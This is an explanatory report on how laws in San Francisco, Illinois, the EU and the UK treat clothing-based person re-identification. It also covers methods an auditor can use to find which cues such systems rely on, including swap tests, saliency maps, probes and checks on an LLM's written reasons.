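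A wider part of the ordinance probably does cover the jacket search. It applies to "surveillance technology", which includes software that processes visual information someone could associate with an individual. Before using such technology, a department normally has to produce an impact report, go through a public hearing, and then get a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The city also applies this rule to tools that don't use faces. In February 2026, the Board approved amendments to the airport's policy on plate readers and parking guidance, according to the Council on Information Technology's *Airport* (2026).

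But this rule is much weaker for the police than the ban. They can start using a new technology if they submit a policy within a year, and can continue after that unless the Board rejects it. The ordinance also allows an exemption for the police's public safety cameras, and it's unclear whether that would cover software that searches the recordings.

Police may also get face-search results from someone else. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans and found that officials in six of the cities described such loopholes. In a San Francisco case, police circulated a picture of a suspect, and a regional intelligence centre outside the ban's jurisdiction replied with a name from a face search. City officials objected, and the police department said it would not be able to use such identifications in future.

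The ordinance is more permissive when an outside agency searches for a person by their jacket. Departments may generally receive information that others have gathered with surveillance technology, but they need the Board's approval for an agreement to receive it regularly.

### Illinois's closed list

The Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois General Assembly, 2008) regulates retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Its definition of biometric identifiers excludes photographs, tattoo descriptions, and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour.

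The Act doesn't apply to the police search, because its definition of a private entity excludes state and local government agencies. If a shopping centre ran the same search, the Act still wouldn't cover the man's jacket or his build. An embedding that reflects his body shape may hold far more detail than a note of his height and weight, but body shape isn't on the Act's list.

If the shopping centre's network used his face, a court would have to decide whether it had made a "scan of face geometry". DeepFace matches that phrase well because it located 67 points on each face and warped the picture to fit them. A body network has no separate step that measures the face.

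The Act also covers "biometric information", but this does little to extend it to clothing. The Illinois General Assembly limited the term to information based on one of the listed identifiers and excluded anything derived from the items it had ruled out.

### Bodily characteristics in European law

European Union law defines biometric data by a general description instead of a closed list. Under Article 4(14) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, biometric data are personal data that result from specific technical processing relating to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A separate directive on police data uses the same definition and lets police process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary.

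A jacket isn't a characteristic of the body. Wearing it every day is behaviour in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to count that as a behavioural characteristic like a way of walking. The man's face and build clearly meet the first condition, but his build may fail the second because many people have a similar one. Even without biometric data, the record of his route is personal data if the police can link it to an identifiable man, so the ordinary data-protection rules still apply.

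Article 3(34) of the EU's AI Act (2024) defines biometric data without the condition about unique identification, so information about build can count even if it fits many people. But the Act's strictest rules on searches like this one apply to "remote biometric identification". This means using an AI system to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with data in a reference database. The examples of relevant features in Recital 15, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, include the face, gait, posture and body shape, but not clothing.

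The jacket-only search therefore falls outside this definition. The other version comes much closer, but it is uncertain whether a day's recordings of unnamed passers-by count as a "reference database", as a collection of custody photographs clearly would. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices exclude clothes and accessories from biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their biometric data. Categorisation differs from identification, but the exclusion suggests that the Commission doesn't regard clothing as biometric.

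The AI Act also treats live searches differently from searches of recordings. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as searches for certain victims and for suspects in listed serious crimes. The invented search uses recordings, so the ban doesn't apply even if the network uses the face. Searches of recordings can fall under the Act's high-risk duties, including rules on authorisation. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

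### The British government's own jacket example

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) described police searching hundreds of hours of recordings from a high street for someone wanted for a violent offence, using the colour and style of the person's jacket. The Home Office classed this as "object recognition", along with searches for hats, bags and vehicles, and said such technologies do not use biometric data. Its examples of biometric technology included recognition by voice or gait.

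That classification is right if the network responds only to the jacket. If it also uses the man's face, the search involves biometric data under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which defines the term much as the GDPR does. If it uses his build, the question is again whether build can uniquely identify him. The officer would see the same search screen in each case and might get the same 50 results.

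The consultation asked whether a new law should cover technology that identifies clothing, belongings or vehicles. The government replied on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promising a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". The introduction also refers to "overt surveillance technologies", which could include searching for a person by their jacket, but it doesn't mention clothing. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement published the same day, promises a new watchdog and a specific law on police use of face recognition, but it doesn't mention clothing either.

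None of this is law yet. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that the Police Reform Bill had not yet gone before Parliament when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded to the plans. For now, police rely on common-law powers and on data-protection, equality and human rights law.

### When training chooses the feature

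Lawmakers have good reasons to give faces and fingerprints special protection. A person can take off a jacket but can't replace a face, so a stolen or misused face template can cause harm for decades. A rule about a named feature is also easy to apply to a fingerprint reader, because the reader's designers decided what it would measure.

The designers of a re-identification network don't directly decide which cues it uses, so the cues can change from one version to the next. A supplier could retrain its network on people in several outfits to make it more accurate, and the new version might rely more on faces. The update could then turn object recognition into biometric identification, even if the product's name and purpose stayed the same. Wessler, the ACLU attorney, told MIT Technology Review that "biometric data" is far from clearly defined. It generally refers to lasting characteristics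 rather than clothes, he said, but attributes such as body size blur the distinction.

The network can also use different cues within one search. If 30 of the 50 figures have their backs to the camera, it can't have used their faces, but it may have used the faces of the other 20. Under a strict reading of San Francisco's ban, some results from the same search could be lawful and others unlawful.

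It is also unclear how much the face must contribute before an identification is "based on" it, because none of the definitions sets a minimum. Suppose the match threshold is 0.90, two figures score 0.91 and 0.97, and blurring the face lowers each score by 0.03. The first figure falls to 0.88 and no longer matches, while the second falls to 0.94 and still does. The face contributed equally to both scores, but only the first match depended on it.

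The EU and UK definitions refer to processing "relating to" bodily characteristics. This wording might cover even information about the body that an embedding contains but the system never uses. San Francisco's phrase "based on" suggests that the face has to play some part in the identification.

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by requiring suppliers to blur faces before the pictures reach the network. An inspector could check this fairly easily, but the pictures would still show a person's build and hair, and the network could still follow someone by their jacket.

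### Rules on function, purpose or database

Another approach is to regulate what the police do with the system. In its response to the British consultation, JUSTICE (2026) called for a technology-neutral law based on purpose and function, covering law-enforcement tools that identify, classify, match, monitor, profile or infer information about people. Under such a law, the jacket search would need the same basic justification whether the network used the jacket, the face or both.

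The main objection is that these verbs cover too much. They would cover a program that matches names in two case files, and might cover simple software that counts people in a crowd. San Francisco defines surveillance technology so broadly that it has to list 17 exclusions, from photocopiers to parking-ticket devices. A narrower rule could apply only when software links sightings of the same person across cameras or over time. Legislators would still have to decide whether following someone between two cameras for a minute should count.

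Rules based on purpose would allow a search for a murderer more readily than one for someone who dropped litter. This seems to fit public opinion on face recognition. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, 91% accepted police face searches of recorded footage for murder, 83% for burglary, theft and robbery, and 61% for antisocial behaviour. But police can state a purpose vaguely or find a new one later. A timeline made to solve a robbery might also show the man visiting a clinic or attending a protest, so restricting the first search would do little good if officers could freely reuse its results.

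Legislators could also restrict which databases police may search. The Home Office proposes to consider a database's size and nature, and whether the government collected the data for another purpose, such as issuing passports. This works well for matching a face against official photographs. But the jacket search doesn't need an official database, because the software builds its own gallery from the recordings. A database rule would cover that search only if it treated the recordings as a database and limited how many cameras and days police could search. Even without those limits, the rule could restrict looking up a name in another database afterward.

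These approaches work better together. The law could apply whenever a system is used to follow or identify a person, and the purpose of the search and the amount of data could determine who has to approve it. Special rules for storing face templates could remain. The Home Office's list of privacy factors already includes the seriousness of the harm, the number of people affected, and whether police are trying to locate or identify someone. But the Home Office proposes to apply that list only to biometric technologies and inferential ones, which infer emotions or actions from movement, so its own jacket example would not be assessed as long as it counts as object recognition.

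In its *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework*, the Home Office aims for an adaptable system, to reduce the risk of the law falling behind technology. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposed putting general rules and key safeguards in an Act of Parliament and the details in secondary instruments, which governments can usually change more quickly. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects to the government's reliance on codes of practice, which it says offer little legal accountability if police breach them. That objection is a good reason to put the rule on tracking people in the Act and use a code for details such as how many cameras a search may cover.

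## How can an auditor find out what a system responds to?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed able to read, spell and do arithmetic. He answered by tapping his foot, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to reason. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst removed one source of information at a time to find out what the horse was responding to, as he described in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*.

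Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated each test knowing the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that tiredness or restlessness in the horse couldn't explain the difference.

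He then put large blinders on Hans. The horse was right in 6% of tests when he couldn't see the questioner and 89% when the questioner stepped into view. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain his failures.

Smaller blinders had misled earlier testers. When Pfungst used them, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he clearly couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 in which he might have peered round the edge. Von Osten counted both groups as tests in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. Together they gave a success rate of about half, which made it look as if Hans didn't need to see the questioner.

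Hans was watching the questioner's head. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst reported that anyone who made these movements deliberately could control the tapping, though some critics dispute that he showed this. Such a result would be valuable because adding a cue can show that it is enough to produce the answer, while removing it shows only that the answer depends on it.

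Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used the name of the horse Clever Hans for classifiers that get the right answer from an accidental cue. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on nearly 10,000 photographs. Both were accurate, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner, and the older classifier relied on it. Cutting off the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but hardly affected the neural network's. When the team added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

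### Swapping people and clothes

An auditor, someone who checks a system independently of its maker, can test what a person-recognition system responds to by photographing volunteers in each other's clothes. The auditor uses the same camera, place and light throughout, and takes at least two pictures of each combination of person and clothes. The system then compares the pictures in pairs and gives each pair a similarity score. This swap test needs only those scores, so it works even if the maker keeps the network and its training data secret.

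Suppose the average scores are as follows.

| | Same clothes | Other clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Other person | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Changing the clothes lowers the score by 0.35 when the person is the same and by 0.40 when the person is different, an average of 0.375. Changing the person lowers it by 0.20 when the clothes are the same and by 0.25 when they are different, an average of 0.225. So clothing affects this system's score more than identity does.

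With a match threshold of 0.55, the system would accept a stranger in the same shirt, who scores 0.60, and reject the right person in a different shirt, who scores 0.45. Changing the threshold can't correct both mistakes. Raising it to 0.70 rejects the stranger but still rejects the right person, while lowering it to 0.40 accepts both.

An auditor should report the share of each group that the system accepts at the operator's actual threshold, as well as the average scores, because averages don't show how often these mistakes would happen. For example, if the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, a threshold of 0.55 accepts about 69% of strangers in the same clothes and 16% of the right people in other clothes.

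The threshold also affects the shortcut measure proposed by Li, Gai and Zhang, which compares answers rather than scores. If every pair had the average score for its group, the same network would have a shortcut bias of 1, the maximum, at a threshold of 0.55 and a bias of 0.5 at a threshold of 0.70.

The test can also show whether a "jacket search" responds only to the jacket, which may decide whether the search counts as biometric. In the first column of the table, the clothes stay the same but the score is 0.20 higher for the right person, so something other than clothing must also affect the score. The auditor could repeat the test with everyone facing away from the camera. If the difference fell from 0.20 to 0.05, most of it came from something visible only from the front, probably the face.

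### The same test with sound

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used a related test on sound recordings. They trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They tested each classifier on target recordings with and without the second sound. Their accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.943 to 0.868 for applause without laughter, from 0.889 to 0.713 for birds without wind, and from 0.847 to 0.579 for liquids without a woman's speech. It also fell for cars without a man's speech, but not for dogs without a ticking clock.

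As with Anna's jacket in held-out pictures, testing on similar recordings would have hidden these shortcuts.

The comparison has a weakness, because the team used different recordings instead of removing the laughter or wind from the same ones. A bird classifier trained without wind also did worse on the windless recordings, scoring 0.762 compared with 0.845 on the windy ones, so nearly half of the drop for birds may have come from harder recordings. But an applause classifier trained without laughter did better on the recordings without laughter, so the drop from 0.943 to 0.868 for applause probably understates the effect of the shortcut.

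The same problem can affect a swap test on people. If the volunteers changed clothes after lunch and the light had changed too, the auditor might mistake an effect of the light for an effect of the clothes. Running the same pictures through a second system that is known not to use clothing much would help separate the two effects.

### Heat maps and how to check them

A swap test covers only the cues that the auditor thinks to swap. An auditor who has access to the network's weights can look for others with a saliency map, a heat map that estimates which pixels influenced the output.

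The simplest kind of map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. But when a cue has already made the network nearly certain, changing that cue slightly may have almost no effect on the score. If Anna's coat has raised the probability assigned to her to 0.999, making the coat slightly greener will hardly raise that probability further, so the coat can look unimportant on the map.

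Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag with a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed. It works backwards through the network and divides the output among the pixels, so that

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

where f(x) is the output for picture x and R_p is the share given to pixel p. If the score for "horse" is 10 and the tag's pixels receive 7, the map marks the tag as the main cue.

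This equation guarantees that the shares add up to 10, but many other divisions would too. For example, if a score is a face signal multiplied by a shirt signal, removing either one reduces the score to zero, and there is no single correct way to split the score between them. A heat map therefore depends on the method used to make it as well as on the network.

An auditor can test a saliency map by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the original can't be showing what the network learned. Some well-known methods have failed this check because their maps mainly trace edges in the picture. A face has many strong edges, so such a map can highlight the eyes and mouth convincingly even if the network identifies people by their coats.

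As a second check, an auditor can train a copy of the network on shuffled labels. The copy has to memorise its pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned a useful pattern. A map that passes both checks depends on the weights and the training, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels. To test that, the auditor can cover the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes.

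### Covering one per cent of a picture

Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, tested heat maps this way on nine face-recognition models, using 10 to 20 pictures of each of 1,000 celebrities. They compared two pictures of the same person and mapped which areas contributed to the pictures' similarity.

Before the researchers blackened any pixels, the average similarity was 0.46 for women and 0.48 for men. Blackening the 1% of pixels that the map rated most relevant lowered similarity by an average of 0.115, or about a quarter. Blackening the same number of randomly chosen pixels lowered it by 0.029. With 10% of pixels blackened, the drops were 0.337 for the highest-rated pixels and 0.167 for the random ones.

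The maps for this test all came from one model but also worked on the other eight. Borsukiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use similar parts of the face. Random pixels are a weak comparison, though, because many fall on hair or background. A fixed mask over the nose and eyes might do nearly as well without any map. Random positions within the face, or a map made for someone else, would be a stricter comparison.

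Part of the drop in similarity may also come from the mask's black colour rather than the importance of what it covered. Similarity fell most for East Asian and white people, whether the blacked-out pixels were highlighted or random, and the researchers suggest that black may disrupt pictures of lighter skin more.

One map is weak evidence of what the system responds to, even for one person. For one of the celebrities, the background made up 0.3% of the most relevant pixels in one picture and 28.2% in another. An auditor who looked at only one picture could conclude that the system ignored the background or depended heavily on it, depending on which picture it was.

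The choice of cutoff for which pixels a map highlights can be just as misleading. In one example, when the map showed only the strongest responses, more than 88% of the highlighted pixels were on the nose, but thousands of other pixels each contributed about a tenth as strongly. If 100 pixels have a strength of 1 and 5,000 have a strength of 0.1, the weaker ones contribute five times as much in total, yet a map of only the strongest omits them.

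### Lipstick as a cue for gender

An auditor can combine maps instead of judging them one at a time. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) does this for classifiers that predict a person's gender or age from a picture of the face. It divides each picture into 19 regions, such as lips, hair, glasses and background, and averages the heat in each region across all the test pictures that contain it. If the lips cover 50 pixels with a total heat of 30, for example, they score 0.6 for that picture. Averaging over pixels keeps large regions such as the hair from scoring highly just because of their size.

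To test FaceX, the team planted cues in the training data. In one set, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. Individual heat maps for the resulting gender classifier highlighted the mouth in only some pictures, but the lips ranked first in the combined map. FaceX also displays the small image patches with the most heat. These patches showed lipstick, a detail that a score for the lip region alone could not show.

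The lips also ranked first in a gender classifier trained on the same collection, CelebA, with no planted cue. They ranked thirteenth in a classifier trained on FairFace, a collection balanced by gender and race. The CelebA classifier therefore probably used lipstick as a cue, since women in that collection wear it much more often than men do.

FaceX was less successful with some other planted cues. When glasses predicted gender, they ranked sixth, behind nearby regions such as the eyes and nose. When earrings predicted gender, they ranked fifth and the lips ranked first, perhaps because the women with earrings usually wore lipstick too.

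When the team planted two cues together, both ranked in the top three in only four of twelve tests. The map may have failed, or the classifier may have learned only one of the cues, which would be consistent with gradient starvation. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no solid ground truth, because planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Adding lipstick to photographs of men and removing it from photographs of women would test the classifier's use of lipstick more directly.

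### What a probe can and cannot show

To use a linear probe, an auditor needs access to a system's embeddings but not its weights. Metz and colleagues used these simple models to predict gender and viewpoint from body embeddings. An auditor could train one to predict the colour of a person's coat, then test it on people who were not in its training data.

A successful probe shows only that the embedding contains the colour. To test whether the system uses it, the auditor can remove what the probe found. If v is the direction in the embedding that separates green coats from others, scaled to a length of 1, the edited embedding is

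z′ = z − (z · v) v

In an invented example, each picture's embedding has three entries, and the third records the coat. Anna in her green coat has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), a stranger in a green coat has (0, 0.6, 0.8), and Anna in a red jacket has (0.6, 0, −0.8). Anna's picture in the green coat has a similarity of 0.64 to the stranger's picture and −0.28 to her own picture in the red jacket. Without the third entry, its similarity is 0 to the stranger's picture and 0.36 to her own, so the coat caused the wrong match.

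In a real embedding, one direction may encode several features. If people in green coats also tend to have long hair, removing the direction could remove information about hair too. Other directions may also contain information about the coat, which the system could still use. A small change in the scores therefore doesn't rule out that the system responds to the coat.

### Systems that give reasons in words

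Some re-identification systems now include a language model that can compare candidates. *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2026) describes using one to reorder a list of matches, and Dominguez-Dager and colleagues had earlier used a vision-language model in a similar way. ReID-R, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues present in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026), goes further. It describes two pictures in writing, compares the people in words, and then gives a verdict.

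In one example from the ReID-R paper, two people wore almost identical shirts and trousers. ReID-R rejected the match, and its written reason was that one person was a woman and the other a man. In another example, it accepted a match despite blurring and cited a large bag. The paper presents such explanations as verifiable support for the decisions.

An investigator can verify that both people have a bag, but it is much harder to verify that the bag led to ReID-R's verdict. Training did not directly reward descriptions for giving the real basis of a verdict. ReID-R earned rewards for a correct verdict, for the required format and, when the verdict was correct, for descriptions that a separate model rated as fitting the pictures. Suppose both people wear the same orange coat and carry similar bags. If the coat determined the verdict but the description mentioned only the bags, the description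 would still be true and ReID-R could still earn the full reward.

The written reason may partly influence the verdict, because the model produces the reason first and takes it into account. But the model can still use the pictures, including details that the reason leaves out.

ReID-R also explains only the later part of the search. An ordinary network, which gives no written reasoning, first selects the five most similar pictures from the gallery, and ReID-R then compares the person sought with each of them. If the first network selected all five for their orange coats, ReID-R could give five sensible explanations about posture and hair without revealing why those people were on the list. If the first network left out the right person, ReID-R would give no explanation for that person.

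The written reasons also don't come with much higher accuracy. On PRCC with changed clothes, ReID-R had a rank-1 accuracy of 46.4%, compared with 48.1% for an earlier system, IRM. On Market-1501, special training raised the language model's result from 96.3% to 96.5%. On CUHK03, the gain was larger, from 85.6% to 87.7%.

Zhang and colleagues say that ReID-R focuses on lasting features such as posture rather than clothing colour, but some of their examples cite a dark jacket, a bag, or clothes and a backpack. These examples don't support the claim that the system has learned to ignore clothing.

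An auditor can test a stated reason by removing the bag from one picture and running the comparison again. If the verdict changes, the bag probably mattered. If it doesn't, the bag may still have contributed, because the coat could have been enough without it. The auditor would then have to change the bag and the coat, separately and together. Giving the bag to a stranger would show whether it can also cause a false match.

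A model's stated reasons still help an auditor decide what to test. When the researchers gave a similar task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, its explanation cited a bicycle as evidence of identity. An auditor could then test the model on different people with the same bicycle.

### Cues that nobody thought to test

The neural network in the 2019 study ignored the horse tag but used added borders as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square pictures, so software added borders to the others, and on aeroplane pictures these were usually plain blue. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing this shortcut.

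The researchers did not notice that the network responded to the border until they used a program to group similar heat maps. They confirmed the finding by changing how the software filled in the borders, which strongly affected the network's output. The same method had separated the older classifier's heat maps for horses into four groups, which centred on a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Once the maps are grouped, a person has to look at only a few examples from each group.

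Bolaños and colleagues automated the next step too. They isolated the parts of a recording that most affected the classifier, had six audio-language models describe them, and kept a description if at least three models agreed. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, birds with wind, it produced only "continuous sound". It also produced some wrong descriptions, such as "explosion" for applause, so someone still had to listen to the recordings.

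Problems in other fields can suggest further tests. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists background textures, hospital identifiers, scanner properties and sensor noise among the accidental cues that researchers have found. For street cameras, an auditor might also test for the time stamp, the camera's position and the way the software crops each person.

Even a well-designed swap test can miss a cue that is the same in every photo. In the earlier table, two different people in different clothes have a similarity of 0.20. If the auditor photographed everyone against the same wall, the wall could have caused part of that score, and the table would not show it. Photographing half of the pairs in different places would reveal the effect. If each cue has two versions, every added cue doubles the number of combinations to test, so five cues require 32.

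### Edited pictures and changing conditions

Editing software lets an auditor test thousands of outfits without photographing anyone again. But an edit can blur the edge of a collar, change the skin tone near it or leave a compression trace, and the system may respond to that change instead of the new shirt. Such effects can be large. Burgert and colleagues found that false edges alone lowered accuracy.

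As a control, the auditor can have the software replace Anna's shirt with an identical copy. If that lowers her score by 0.10 and a different shirt lowers it by 0.35, about 0.25 of the drop comes from the change of shirt, assuming both edits leave similar traces. A smaller set of real clothing swaps can show whether the edited pictures give similar results to real ones.

A system that passes in one setting may also fail in another. Volunteers tested in summer might wear distinctive shirts, while in January most people on a platform may wear dark coats. Clothing would then distinguish people less well, and hats and scarves might hide more of their faces. A new camera, a different way of cropping pictures, or retraining on one day's footage could also change the result.

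The size of the test limits what a pass can prove. If a system makes no false matches on 300 independent pairs of strangers in the same clothes, its true false-match rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The evidence would be weaker if all 300 pairs were drawn from the same ten volunteers, because the pairs would not be independent.

### What an auditor would need

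For a swap test, an auditor needs to submit pictures to the exact version of the system in use, with the operator's settings, and receive the scores. A ranked list without scores is less informative, but it can still show whether a stranger in Anna's coat ranks above Anna in a different coat. The auditor should choose the test pictures and keep some of them private so that the maker can't adjust the system to pass that particular test.

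Saliency maps require access to the network's inner layers, and usually its weights. If the maker considers these a trade secret, it could let the auditor run the tests on the maker's computers, as long as the auditor can confirm that the network there is the one customers use. Probes require only the embeddings, but embeddings of real people can be sensitive too, because anyone who has them may be able to search for those people.

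Training records would help the auditor choose what to test. The most useful records would show how many people appear in more than one outfit, how many days separate each person's pictures, and whether different people's pictures come from different cameras. If every person appears on only one day, the auditor should suspect from the start that the system responds to clothing and background. The maker should also record any later training on a customer's footage.

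To investigate a particular match, the auditor would need the search image, the version of the network, the threshold, the cropping and any blurring, and the scores of all the leading candidates. The record should also show which candidate the officer chose and whether later evidence confirmed the choice. It should include candidates just below the threshold, because without them the auditor can't see when the system may have missed the right person.

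Keeping all these pictures would create its own privacy risk. Deleting footage quickly protects the people in it, but an auditor might be unable to rerun a disputed search after seven days, the default retention period that Flock announced. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the pictures from searches that led to a stop or an arrest, under restricted access, and delete the rest on schedule. For routine checks, the auditor could repeat the swap test after every update, using pictures of volunteers.
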